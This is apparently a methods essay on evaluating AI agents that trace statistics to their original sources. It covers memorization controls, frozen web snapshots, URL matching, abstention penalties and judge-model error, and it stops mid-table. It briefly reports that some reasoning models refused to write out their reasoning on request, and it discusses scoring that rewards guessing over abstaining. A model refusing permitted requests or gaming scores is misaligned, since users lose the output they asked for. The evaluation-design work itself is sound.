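A model may answer correctly because it saw the claim and its source in training. To check for this, Bosse and colleagues ran a no-tools control, in which each model had to answer from memory. On Validate Claim, the models averaged 0.61 in this control, against 0.62 for agents on the live web. Bosse and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models remembered the topics or were good at guessing which claims are plausible. On Derive Number and Gather Evidence, the models could do almost nothing without tools. Bosse and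 colleagues show the result for Find Original Source only in a chart, and they list it among the tasks where memory had a less pronounced effect.

A low score on source tracing without tools doesn't rule out that the model remembers the sources. The agent has to return a web address, and a model may know exactly which study a claim comes from but get the DOI wrong. Once it can search, it can use what it remembers to go straight to the page. A better control would also ask for the author and title, and count the source as remembered if the model gets them right.

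Press and colleagues also removed the questions that a model could answer from memory. They put each excerpt to GPT-4o five times without tools and threw out the 124 it could answer, almost half of their collection. This filtering works only for the model that did it, and even then imperfectly, since GPT-4o later answered 7.6% of the remaining questions without tools when the prompt included a worked example. The table gives each model's best CiteME score with and without tools, and the last column is calculated from those two scores.

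| Model | Without tools | With tools | Minimum share solved of questions not remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 35.3% | 30% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.5% | 27.7% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.2% | 43.7% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.4% | 29.4% | 23% |
| o1-mini | 16.0% | 34.5% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 38.7% | 61.3% | 37% |

The last column assumes that a model with tools still gets right everything it could answer from memory. On that assumption, o1-preview was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at finding papers it didn't already know, although its total score was almost 18 points higher. If o1-preview got some of the remembered answers wrong when it searched, it must have found more new ones, so 37% is a minimum. Results for each question would show whether this happened. A benchmark that runs a no-tools control should publish them, or at least report each model's score on the questions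 it failed without tools.

A source-tracing test could also compare claims from before and after each model's training cutoff. FutureSearch ran a similar check on its forecasting benchmark, looking at whether a model with a late cutoff had a larger advantage on questions closest to that cutoff. The official cutoff is only a rough guide. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, but it answered none of five questions about that month's events correctly, and FutureSearch judged that its recallable knowledge faded around March.

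Memorization becomes a bigger problem once a benchmark is public, because its questions and answers can end up in training data. CiteME is free to download, so a high score from a model trained after 2024 would need a careful check. Bosse and colleagues published one example of each task and kept the rest private. The propaganda question is one of the published examples, so the team should probably exclude it from scoring.

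Because the test is private, outsiders can't see whether an accepted list leaves out a correct page, how many claims have no origin, or whether two annotators would agree. Epoch AI reports Deep Research Bench results, but it takes them from FutureSearch's leaderboard, so they aren't an independent check. FutureSearch also uses the tasks to improve its own research tools, which gives it an interest in what the benchmark rewards, although the June 2026 leaderboard lists only other companies' models. Researchers who want to run the benchmark have to email the company.

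A team can restrict access to its questions and still allow some outside checking. CheckThat! makes its training data available to anyone who signs a declaration, and BrowseComp-Plus tests search agents in a fixed retrieval environment, which makes results easier to reproduce (Chen, 2026). A source-tracing team could keep its current questions private and publish them when it retires them, along with the recorded chains and accepted lists, so that outsiders could judge the quality of the retired answers. For the current set, an independent group could trace a random sample from scratch and report how often it reached the same source.

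## Setting up the web the agent searches

Once its claims and accepted lists are ready, a team has to decide which web the agents will search. People trace claims on the live web, so using it makes the test realistic, but it changes between runs. If a new model scores higher in December than an older one did in June, the new model may be better at tracing, or the questions may have become easier.

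### Why not use the live web?

Some changes to web pages make an instance harder. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, includes a check that revisits the pages agents cited. By then, a page may have changed, moved, disappeared or started blocking visitors. If that page was the only accepted source for a claim, later agents will fail on an instance that earlier agents could solve.

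Other changes make an instance easier. A fact-checker may trace the same claim and publish the result, and then one search finds the answer. The test's answers can also leak onto the web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al.) cites a finding that pages on Hugging Face revealed 3% of the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of difficult questions.

Search rankings shift even when no page changes. Google and its competitors don't disclose how they rank pages and can change the method at any time, so an original source that ranked third in June may rank thirtieth in December.

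Limiting a search engine to pages from before a certain date is an easy remedy, but it works badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested it on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff. The text of one 2016 article was unchanged, but its list of related stories included a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but described events from 2023 and 2024. The figures of 71% and 81% are approximate because a language model judged the pages, and it agreed exactly with human labels 76% of the time.

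Later information does less harm in source tracing than in forecasting, because it spoils an instance only if it points to the original source. But an update can also remove the figure from a page, and a date filter can't prevent that.

### How RetroSearch works

FutureSearch's solution is RetroSearch, a system that gives agents stored copies of web pages. Each search still begins on the live web. Bosse and colleagues describe five steps:

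1. RetroSearch sends the agent's query to Serper, a service that returns Google results.
2. It looks up each result in FutureSearch's store and in other archives.
3. It removes any page that it doesn't find there.
4. A language model writes a new snippet, the short text under each result, from the stored copy.
5. The agent receives the remaining results in Google's usual format.

The model that writes the snippets, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, is given only the first 5,096 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. This could matter for statistics, because a RetroSearch snippet can't show a figure from page 30 of a report, while Google's own snippets often quote the passage that matches the query. The agent has to guess whether the report is worth reading from a snippet based only on its opening.

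The main outside archive is Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Most news sites block its crawler, so it is little help in supplying missing news stories that relay a claim.

FutureSearch fills its own store when it creates an instance. A program searches for background on the subject, uses the results to develop more specific search strategies, and expands each into further searches. For a question about notable cybersecurity incidents, it might search for ransomware attacks, data breaches and annual security reports. A scraping service then downloads the pages. Bosse and colleagues chose not to use an agent for this, so that the store wouldn't be better suited to agents that search the same way.

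The source-tracing instances had a median of 38,518 stored pages, ranging from about 15,000 to 63,000. Of the eight task types, only Gather Evidence had more. During a run, agents can also reach pages that FutureSearch stored for other instances in the same period. FutureSearch's leaderboard page still lists the same five steps and gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 pages per task.

Even stores this large may lack some of the pages a task depends on, though perhaps only a dozen matter. The crawl that Bosse and colleagues describe finds pages by searching, whereas someone tracing a claim also follows links. A report that a news story links to may not come up in any of the crawl's searches. A team building a store for source tracing should therefore also download the pages that the starting page links to, the pages those link to, and so on. At 30 links per page, three steps would add about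 28,000 pages, similar to the number in existing stores.

### Live and frozen scores

Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models on both the live web and RetroSearch within two months. The table shows the models' average scores across all eight task types, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | RetroSearch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
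| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, non-thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, non-thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 | −0.04 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |

Nine of the 11 models scored lower on RetroSearch than on the live web, and the average drop was about 0.03. The models ranked in a similar order on both, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). The ranking is not reliable for models with close scores. On the live web o3 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 0.06, but on RetroSearch they tied. Some of these differences are due to chance, because an agent may choose different searches when run again, and each model had only two attempts at each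 instance.

The averages are weak evidence about source tracing because it makes up about an eighth of the benchmark. If o3's source-tracing score had fallen by 0.4 and nothing else had changed, its overall score would have dropped by the same 0.05. But its source-tracing score may not have changed. Bosse and colleagues show the differences for each task type only in a chart.

Two other comparisons had different results. *DR³-Eval* (2026) tested two models on both a prepared collection and the live web, and their results showed no obvious systematic difference between the two settings. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model scored moderately lower with live search than with stored search on the tests that depended most on retrieval. The stored search returned highly relevant documents, while live search brought in less useful ones. Freezing the web can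 therefore lower scores if the store lacks useful pages, or raise them if it leaves out distracting ones.

### Missing pages and live rankings

If the store lacks the original source, an agent can answer correctly only by remembering the address. In source tracing, the team can easily check for this before the first run by looking up every accepted address in the store. Forecasting questions have no such list of addresses. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used RetroSearch for forecasting, and their agent leaned toward the wrong outcome in all eight attempts on 89 of 200 difficult questions. They couldn't tell whether the store lacked the critical information, the question was too hard, or something unlikely had happened.

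Missing relays are harder to notice, and they usually make an instance too easy. On the live web, Georgetown's summary, Stanford's policy brief or the magazine story from 2023 can mislead an agent tracing the propaganda study. If the crawl had missed those pages, the agent would have had few plausible alternatives to the journal article. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that they could predict the path to a right answer and make sure its pages were there, but could not do the same for the many paths to wrong answers. A missing relay can also make an instance harder if it was the only page that named the study.

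The team can find these gaps by running a few different agents on the live web while the store is new. It can then add every page the agents opened or returned by mistake. This brings back some of the bias that Bosse and colleagues wanted to avoid by not using agents, but the agents' pages only supplement a broad crawl.

Live rankings cause a different kind of error. Suppose a fact-checker identifies an obscure report as the source of a popular figure, and hundreds of sites then link to it. RetroSearch would remove the fact-check if it was newer than the store, but the report would still rank higher than before. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that in forecasting tests, a search engine may likewise rank pages higher because of what happened later.

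Bosse and colleagues assumed that the effect was minimal and took no steps to prevent it. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, offers some support for this. Its snapshot search slightly favored research papers and software packages that became prominent after the cutoff, about as much as live search did. The effect could still be larger for an original source that becomes well known because someone traced a claim to it.

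The five steps also imply that RetroSearch gets worse with age. If a search returns ten pages and seven are newer than the store, the agent sees only three. If Google drops a page from its index, the page can't appear in the results even though the store has a copy. The agent could still open the copy, but only if it got the address from another page or from memory. The comparison of live and frozen scores took place within two months, so it couldn't detect either problem.

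Bosse et al. and Liptay et al. both expect to make new snapshots periodically, because newer models' training data includes events after the snapshot. Each new snapshot requires rerunning the older models to keep their scores comparable with those of newer models.

### A fixed collection with its own search engine

BrowseComp-Plus avoids live search rankings by keeping both the search engine and the pages fixed. Its 830 questions come from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of whether agents can find obscure facts on the web, and they all use a single collection of 100,195 documents.

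Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find pages that supported the answer. Fourteen university students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages covered every part of the question, and searched for more pages when any part was missing. To add distracting documents, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those, and stored the results. The average question has about 6 supporting documents and 76 distracting ones.

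With a fixed collection, researchers can change the search engine and keep everything else the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that matches queries and documents by meaning, a difference of about 14 percentage points with the same documents. With Google's live results, it answered 59.9%. A source-tracing score likewise depends on both the model and the search engine, so a report of the score should name both.

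Chen and colleagues also tested whether the collection was complete. When they gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 14.6% when it had to search with BM25. Human annotators confirmed that the remaining questions were answerable from the documents. An equivalent test for source tracing would give a strong model the starting page, the relays and the original source, and ask which is the original. If the model chooses wrongly, someone should check both the accepted answer and the stored pages.

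Using 100,000 pages instead of the whole web may matter less than one would expect. When Chen and colleagues added over 9 million general web pages and retested two weaker models, accuracy fell by two or three percentage points with the better search engine and rose slightly with BM25. Their conclusions about which search engines and agents worked best didn't change. For source tracing, adding a few dozen near-copies of a claim would probably affect results more than adding millions of unrelated pages.

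Chen and colleagues dropped 137 questions because they couldn't download at least one of the pages o3 had cited. This would be a bigger problem in source tracing, because the same rule would remove some of the claims that are hardest to trace, such as those from paywalled reports, deleted pages and sites that block crawlers.

Their search engine would work well with a RetroSearch-style store, because searching the stored pages directly would give the same results every year and keep pages findable after Google had dropped them. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of professional research, has a similar setup. Models run in its own framework search and open pages from one snapshot, with their built-in web search switched off and the same research budget. Results from the store would look less like Google's, so the team should compare them with live results once, while the store is new.

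### Blocking pages

As with the Snopes page on the Facebook fee, a team has to hide any page where someone has already traced the statistic. Ordinary pages that repeat the statistic should stay, even if they credit the source, because following those credits is part of the task.

Copies and summaries of such a page are hard to block one by one on the live web, so blocking a whole class of sites is safer if the team can identify one. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes a test whose web search blocks prediction markets because their prices are ready-made forecasts. Blocking every fact-checking site would be the nearest equivalent here, but it would also hide any claims that fact-checkers were the first to publish.

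A frozen store makes it easier to find pages that give away the answer, because the team can search all of it. A search for pages that mention both the claim and the name of its original source should find most of them, and a person can then decide which to remove. The team can't remove what the agent already remembers, so blocked instances still need a no-tools control.

### The agent's tools and limits

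Bosse and colleagues used a common agent design called ReAct, short for "reason and act", in which the agent writes out a thought before each action. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they respond, refused to write out their thoughts on request, so the team dropped the written thought for all reasoning models. This didn't reduce performance for the models that could work either way.

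The agent had two tools. One ran a Google search and came with advice on features such as searching for an exact phrase or within one site. The other opened a web address and returned the page's text, or only the relevant excerpts if the page exceeded 65,536 characters (about 10,000 words).

FutureSearch's *A guide for LLM assisted web research* (2025) describes tools that read PDFs as well as web pages. Official reports and scientific papers are often PDFs, so an agent that can't open them may have to rely on a press release instead. FutureSearch found that Anthropic's Claude web products apparently couldn't read PDFs in May 2025, and thought this had probably lowered their scores.

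A model can answer fewer questions correctly when it sees only part of each document. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-4.1 open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

The tools in Deep Research Bench couldn't click, scroll or otherwise interact with a page. An agent with those tools would struggle with a statistics office's interactive table, or with a speech that exists only as a video. A team should check that its tools can read every accepted source, or the instance will be impossible to solve even if the store is complete.

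Each run was limited to 50 actions. Agents rarely reached that limit, and a typical run had 5 to 15 rounds, so the limit probably had little effect on scores. By April 2026, FutureSearch had a newer agent that could run several searches and page reads in each round, and Liptay and colleagues limited it to 10 rounds. FutureSearch had tuned that agent's instructions and tools on Deep Research Bench. It had also changed some of the tasks soon after the 2025 paper, and it warns against comparing the paper's scores directly with the leaderboard's.

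### Short prompts and low elicitation

Elicitation is how much the prompt and surrounding software help a model do its best. Bosse and colleagues chose low elicitation, usually telling the agent in a few sentences to solve the task, without urging it to be thorough or describing an ideal answer.

Bosse and colleagues used short prompts for two reasons. Short prompts are closer to what people type into a chatbot, and they show whether a model looks for the best answer on its own or settles for one that seems good enough, which Bosse and colleagues consider relevant to AI safety. They acknowledge that models might do much better with other prompts.

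The source-tracing prompt defines an original source and gives examples. Before each run, another language model added tips from a prepared list, partly to stop agents from giving up too quickly. But the prompt doesn't tell the agent to check whether the page it has found took the claim from somewhere else. An agent that settles for the first plausible page will often return a relay, so its score without this instruction may understate how well it can trace claims.

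How much a better prompt helps probably depends on the model. Liptay and colleagues tried both a short prompt and a longer one with forecasting advice. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had an average squared error of 0.131 with either prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro worked from research summaries without searching, and its error fell from 0.141 to 0.129 with the longer prompt. If source tracing is similar, a better prompt could change the models' ranking as well as raise their scores.

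Settings outside the prompt can matter more. In BrowseComp-Plus, with the better of the two search engines above, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B answered 13.4% of questions correctly on its low reasoning setting and 34.6% on high. Its searches per question rose from about 2 to about 24. A model that stops after two searches has little chance of following a long citation chain.

A short prompt and default settings make sense for a test meant to predict what ordinary users will get. To find out whether a model *can* trace a claim, the team should also run a version with a high reasoning setting, a prompt that tells the agent to keep looking for earlier sources until it finds none, and enough actions to do so. Publishing both prompts and both scores would show how much of a model's failure comes from stopping early.

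## Scoring one answer

For Find Original Source, Bosse and colleagues score the agent's answer 1 if the returned address is on the accepted list and 0 if it isn't.

According to the task description, the agent should also provide an excerpt that contains the claim. The scoring table lists only the address for this task, although it requires a supporting excerpt for Find Number. The published propaganda question doesn't mention an excerpt either, so an agent can probably get full marks whatever passage it quotes.

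Bosse and colleagues don't say how they compare addresses. The method matters because one article can have several addresses, and an exact comparison would reject a correct one over a single extra character. LaunderBench doesn't have this problem because Jiao and colleagues score how a model presents a claim instead of which address it returns.

### Matching addresses

A program first has to extract the address from the answer. If an answer had an invalid format, Bosse and colleagues retried at least ten times before giving it zero. Commercial products sometimes dropped an address when the team asked them to reformat their own answers, so the team checked these by hand where it could. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, strips formatting marks and stray punctuation before it compares answers. If its scoring program fails, it reports an error instead of a zero so that the failure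 isn't counted as the agent's mistake.

The team can then match the address in this order:

1. Follow redirects to the final page, for the answer and for every address on the accepted list. If a link ends at a home page or a login form, keep the earlier address, because dead links to many different articles can end at the same home page.
2. Strip tracking parameters, the tags after a question mark that tell a site where a visitor came from. Ignore a final slash, a missing "www" and anything after a "#", which usually just marks a place on the page.
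3. Resolve DOIs, so that a DOI link and the publisher's page for the same article match.
4. Treat the landing page, the PDF and any archived copy as one work.
5. Check the result against the accepted list.
6. Send whatever is left to a judge model or a person, along with the accepted source and the recorded citation chain.

In step 2, the program should remove only known tracking tags. In *WebArena* (2023), where agents operate copies of real websites, one accepted address includes a parameter that selects a particular user's merge requests. Without it, the page would show something else. Statistics offices often put a table's year or region in the address in the same way.

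Step 4 can go wrong if the copies differ, which may happen when a statistics office revises a figure. A copy should count only if it contains the claim as the question states it.

An audit of WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks from WebArena, suggests that the last step is worth the effort. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in four settings and had people review every run that the automatic scorer had rejected. In each setting, the agent had completed between 9 and 14 of the rejected tasks, and counting them raised its score by 5 to 8 percentage points. Common causes of the wrong rejections were strict formatting rules and changes to a website that the scorer had missed.

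The review also changed a comparison between two settings. Before it, the agent completed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 actions and 43 with a limit of 25, so allowing more actions seemed to make it worse. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. But Gan and colleagues reviewed only rejected runs, so their corrections could only raise scores. A source-tracing team should also check a sample of accepted answers and publish the scores from before and after the review.

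### Five answers to one question

Suppose the accepted list for the propaganda question contains only the journal article's DOI link. The table shows the scores for five invented answers to that question. Strict matching compares the addresses character by character, and normalized matching uses steps 1 to 5. The human reviewer requires both the right document and a passage from it that supports the claim.

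| Answer | Strict matching | Normalized matching | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the DOI link, with the article's main result | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: the journal's page with a tracking tag, and the same passage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: a PDF without a DOI on a co-author's website, and the same passage | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D: Georgetown's summary of the study, with a sentence from the summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
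| E: the DOI link, with a sentence that appears only in the PTI news story | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Normalized matching and human review both give 3 out of 5, but they disagree about C and E, which a team comparing only the totals would miss. If the reviewer ignored the excerpts, E would also pass and the total would be 4. The same five answers can score from 0.4 to 0.8, depending on the rules.

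### What a right address leaves open

A correct address doesn't guarantee that the page contains the figure. The page may have changed since the annotators read it, or the address may lead to an abstract when the figure is only in the full text. The agent also may not have read the page, since it could have remembered the address or copied it from a search result. It may not have understood the citation chain either. An agent that always returned the first DOI it found could correctly answer the propaganda question and many others whose answer is a paper.

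Checking the excerpt helps with the first problem. A program can search the returned page for the quoted passage, ignoring differences in spacing, quotation marks and dashes. Numbers need more care, because a simple search for "10" would also match part of "100". *TimeWarp* avoids this by matching only whole words, and it can also read "57.7 million" as a number. A judge model or a person then decides whether the passage makes the same claim, allowing for rounding but not for a different definition or time period. The agent should be able to quote more than one passage, because a paper may give its sample size and its result in different places.

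Sometimes a cited page won't open when the team checks it. *LongSearchEval* checks a claim only against the addresses the agent cited, and doesn't search for a replacement if one fails. It retries a page whose stored copy is faulty, and it has a separate category for claims whose cited pages all failed because of timeouts, blocking or similar access problems. That category excludes made-up addresses and readable pages that don't support the claim. A source-tracing test needs the same distinction, because many original sources are on sites that block automated visitors.

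Even a genuine excerpt doesn't prove that the agent opened the original. An agent could copy one of the study's sentences from the PTI story and attach the study's DOI. To rule this out, the team needs a list of the pages the agent visited.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) describes checks of this kind. Agents in its benchmark, KNOWS, research a subject on the live web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. An agent might remember the facts instead of looking them up, so 189 of the 2,716 scoring steps concern the pages it visited. The scoring program downloads the pages in the agent's browsing history and tests whether the information in the finished work could have come from them, using an exact match or a judge model depending on the information. If the task asks for cited sources, the program also checks that they appear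 in the history. One product, Perplexity's Comet browser, didn't supply a history, so the team did these steps by hand.

Gill and colleagues' tasks leave the choice of website open, so they don't require a visit to any particular page. Source tracing allows a stricter check, since the team knows which document the agent should have opened. But a visit doesn't prove that the agent read the page, because an agent that remembered the study might open it only to confirm the address. It seems best to keep visits out of the main score and report how many right answers came without one.

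To test whether the agent understood the chain, the team could ask it for one more passage that shows the page's writer produced the claim. For the propaganda study, this could be the description of the survey. Asking for the whole chain would be less fair, because a good agent may skip relays. Either request also gives the agent a hint to check where the page got its information, so the team has to include it for every model or for none.

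### Credit for getting closer

The existing rule gives the same score to an agent that stops one step before the original source and an agent that returns an unrelated page. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and hope to overcome it by having enough instances. That may work for the benchmark as a whole, but 11 source-tracing instances are too few to show small differences between agents.

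A simple formula for partial credit is

$$s = 1 - \frac{d}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps from the starting page to the original source, and $d$ is the number of steps still to go from the page the agent returned. The original scores 1 and the starting page scores 0, as does any page outside the chain. In a chain of four steps, an agent that stops one step early gets 0.75.

An answer's score depends on the number of steps in the chain, which can be ambiguous. In the propaganda example, PTI's reporter seems to have used both the press release and the study. The direct route from the study to PTI gives a chain of two steps, and the PTI story and the press release each score 0.5. The route through the press release gives three steps, and the PTI story scores 0.33 while the press release scores 0.67. Georgetown's summary scores 0 either way because it isn't in the chain, although it links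 to the full study and would be more useful to a reader than the PTI story.

The formula can also give the worse agent a higher score. On six-step chains, an agent that always stops one step early averages 0.83 without ever finding the original source, while an agent that finds the original three times out of four and otherwise returns something unrelated averages 0.75.

Gill and colleagues found a similar problem with partial scores. Comet averaged 70% on one of their measures but fully completed only 2.7% of the tasks. The team considered one of its slide decks practically unusable, though it scored 0.54 on that measure.

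Partial credit is more useful for comparing attempts at the same task. Gan and colleagues divide each task into equally weighted subgoals and record the share completed after every action, so they can see when an agent makes progress or loses it. For source tracing, the 0/1 score should remain the main result. The team can separately report how often each agent returned a page from the recorded chain, which doesn't require counting steps.

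### When abstaining should pay

An agent that can't find the original source may abstain. If the accepted list contains a source, abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing instead can't lower the agent's score.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $k$, and abstaining scores 0. An agent whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

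$$p - k(1-p)$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$, the agent must be more than 50% likely to be right. That threshold rises to 75% with $k = 3$ and 90% with $k = 9$.

The next table shows how two invented agents score under three penalties. Both agents are given the same 20 claims, all of which have an original source. Agent A answers all 20 and gets 12 right and 8 wrong. Agent B gets 11 right and 2 wrong, and abstains on the other 7.

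| Cost of a wrong answer | Agent A's average | Agent B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.25 |

Agent A scores higher than Agent B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one sixth of a point. With any larger penalty, Agent B scores higher because it gave fewer wrong answers, even though Agent A found one more source.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Kalai and colleagues also had four stronger models answer each question twice and abstain if their answers were inconsistent. This simple remedy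 reduced errors for all four, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

They recommend stating the scoring rule in the question, since a model can't adjust to an unstated penalty. An earlier version of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), suggests wording that gives the confidence threshold and the points for each kind of answer. Anyone who copies it should calculate the penalty themselves, because that version lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3. To avoid negative scores, a team can give 0 for a wrong answer and $k/(1+k)$ for abstaining, which creates the same incentive.

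Claims with no findable origin change the calculation, because abstaining is then the right answer and should earn 1. If the agent thinks there is a probability $u$ that a claim has no findable origin, answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{k+u}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ and $u = 0.3$, the threshold rises from 50% to 65%. Even with no penalty, the agent should abstain if a missing origin is more likely than its answer being right. Including a few claims with missing origins therefore discourages some guessing under the existing 0/1 rule, as long as the agent knows the benchmark may contain them.

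The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the user does with it. A wrong source does little harm if an editor will check it, but a great deal if it goes straight into print. The team can let readers choose the penalty by publishing the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. When a reader asked whether Deep Research Bench separated wrong answers from abstentions, FutureSearch (2025) replied that it didn't, but that from a look at the results, some 70–80% of failures on Find Number seemed to be wrong assertions. There is no comparable estimate for source tracing.

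### When the judge is wrong

A judge model can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe these errors with two numbers. Sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and specificity, $q_0$, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If an agent's true accuracy is $\theta$, its expected score is

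$$E = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

In one example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. An agent with a true accuracy of 0.2 would then score 0.42, and one with a true accuracy of 0.5 would score 0.60. These scores overstate both agents' accuracy and shrink the gap between them from 0.30 to 0.18. Above a true accuracy of 0.75, the scores understate accuracy instead, and a perfect agent would score 0.90.

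If the team knows both error rates, it can work backward from the raw score $\hat p$ to the true accuracy:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

To estimate the error rates, the team needs answers that people have also graded. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the error rates above and a raw score of 0.3, it would need about 200 such answers for a confidence interval narrower than 0.1, even if the test were unlimited in size. The correction may also fail when the team compares models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction's assumptions may not hold equally well for every model. For example, a judge might be more lenient toward a model that argues persuasively for its wrong sources. Hiding the agent's name and reasoning from the judge should reduce this risk.

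The matching procedure above sends the judge only the answers that aren't on the accepted list, which changes the bias. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the list recognizes 60 of them. The judge gets the other 40, of which 10 are right and 30 are wrong. With the same error rates, it accepts 9 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, for a total score of 78. If it had judged all 100 answers, the score would have been 72, closer to the true 70, because its two kinds of error would have partly canceled out. Using the list first reduces the mistakes from 16 to 10, but 9 of those 10 raise the score.

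Relays are a likely cause of such mistakes. The PTI story matches the propaganda claim word for word, while the study reports percentages, so a judge that looks for support could easily choose the story over the study. The judge should be given the recorded chain and the list of tempting wrong pages, and a person should review every answer it accepts.

In a small test, people can do all of this judging. Bosse and colleagues ran 11 models twice on 11 source-tracing instances on the live web, producing 242 answers. The accepted list would settle some of those. In larger tests, it helps to measure how often the judge agrees with people. Gill and colleagues' scoring programs agreed with an expert on 82% of 100 decisions, and on 89% of another 100 that all relied on a model's judgment. These figures combine both kinds of error, so they can't be used in Lee and colleagues' correction.

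### What a perfect agent would score

Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score about 0.8 across the whole benchmark, and they give judge error as one of the causes. In Lee and colleagues' formula, a perfect agent's expected score equals the judge's sensitivity, so judge error alone would explain the 0.8 only if the judges rejected one right answer in five. Subjective answers probably account for some of the loss. In Validate Claim, for instance, agents lose points for disagreeing with a human analyst's probability, even if their own estimate is better.

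In source tracing, a perfect agent's score depends mostly on the accepted lists. It would score 1 if all the lists were complete and the matching worked, but 9 out of 11, or 0.82, if 2 of the 11 lists lacked the true original.

The estimated ceiling affects how close agents seem to be to skilled people. Bosse and colleagues assume that a smart generalist with ample time would reach it, but they report no human scores. They calculate that agents closed about 45% of the gap to the ceiling in a year, as the best score rose from GPT-4 Turbo's 0.27 to o3's 0.51. The figure would be 56% with a ceiling of 0.7 and 38% with a ceiling of 0.9.

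By June 2026, the best score on FutureSearch's leaderboard was 0.553, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The earlier ceiling estimate of 0.8 may not apply to this score, because the benchmark had almost doubled in size by then and the leaderboard gives no new estimate.

A team can estimate the highest score its test allows by giving a sample of instances to skilled people who haven't seen the answers and have unlimited time. The team scores their answers by the same rules it uses for agents, and a separate reviewer then checks every answer marked wrong. The share of answers that the rules reject but the reviewer finds correct estimates how much of the score a perfect agent would lose.

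## Comparing models of different size and cost

A team choosing an agent for source tracing would want each model's score on that task. Bosse and colleagues show those scores only in a chart, and FutureSearch's leaderboard shows results by task type only on a radar chart. Both give numerical scores only as averages over all task types.

A model's average score is weak evidence of how well it does on any one type of task. The leaderboard averages the scores within each type and then across types. If there are still eight types, a model could lead another by 0.1 on seven of them, trail it by 0.3 on source tracing, and still lead by 0.05 overall. The averages are better evidence of whether a larger or more expensive model does better web research in general.

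### Size and generation

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.45 to 0.41 on the live web and by 0.46 to 0.36 on stored pages. Flash's scores are from its better setting in each case. Bosse and colleagues wrote that larger models "significantly outperform" smaller ones, but they gave only this pair as an example and reported no significance test.

On the leaderboard of 10 June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort came first with a score of 0.553 and cost $0.53 per task. Sonnet 4.6, the next model down in Anthropic's range, scored 0.549 at $0.46, also at high effort. Haiku 4.5, from the smallest tier, scored 0.455 at $0.10 on low effort. The gap of 0.098 between Opus and Haiku may not be due to size alone, because the two also differ in generation and effort. Other rows of the leaderboard allow comparisons in which only one of these factors changes.

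| Model and effort | What changed | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, low | | 0.455 | |
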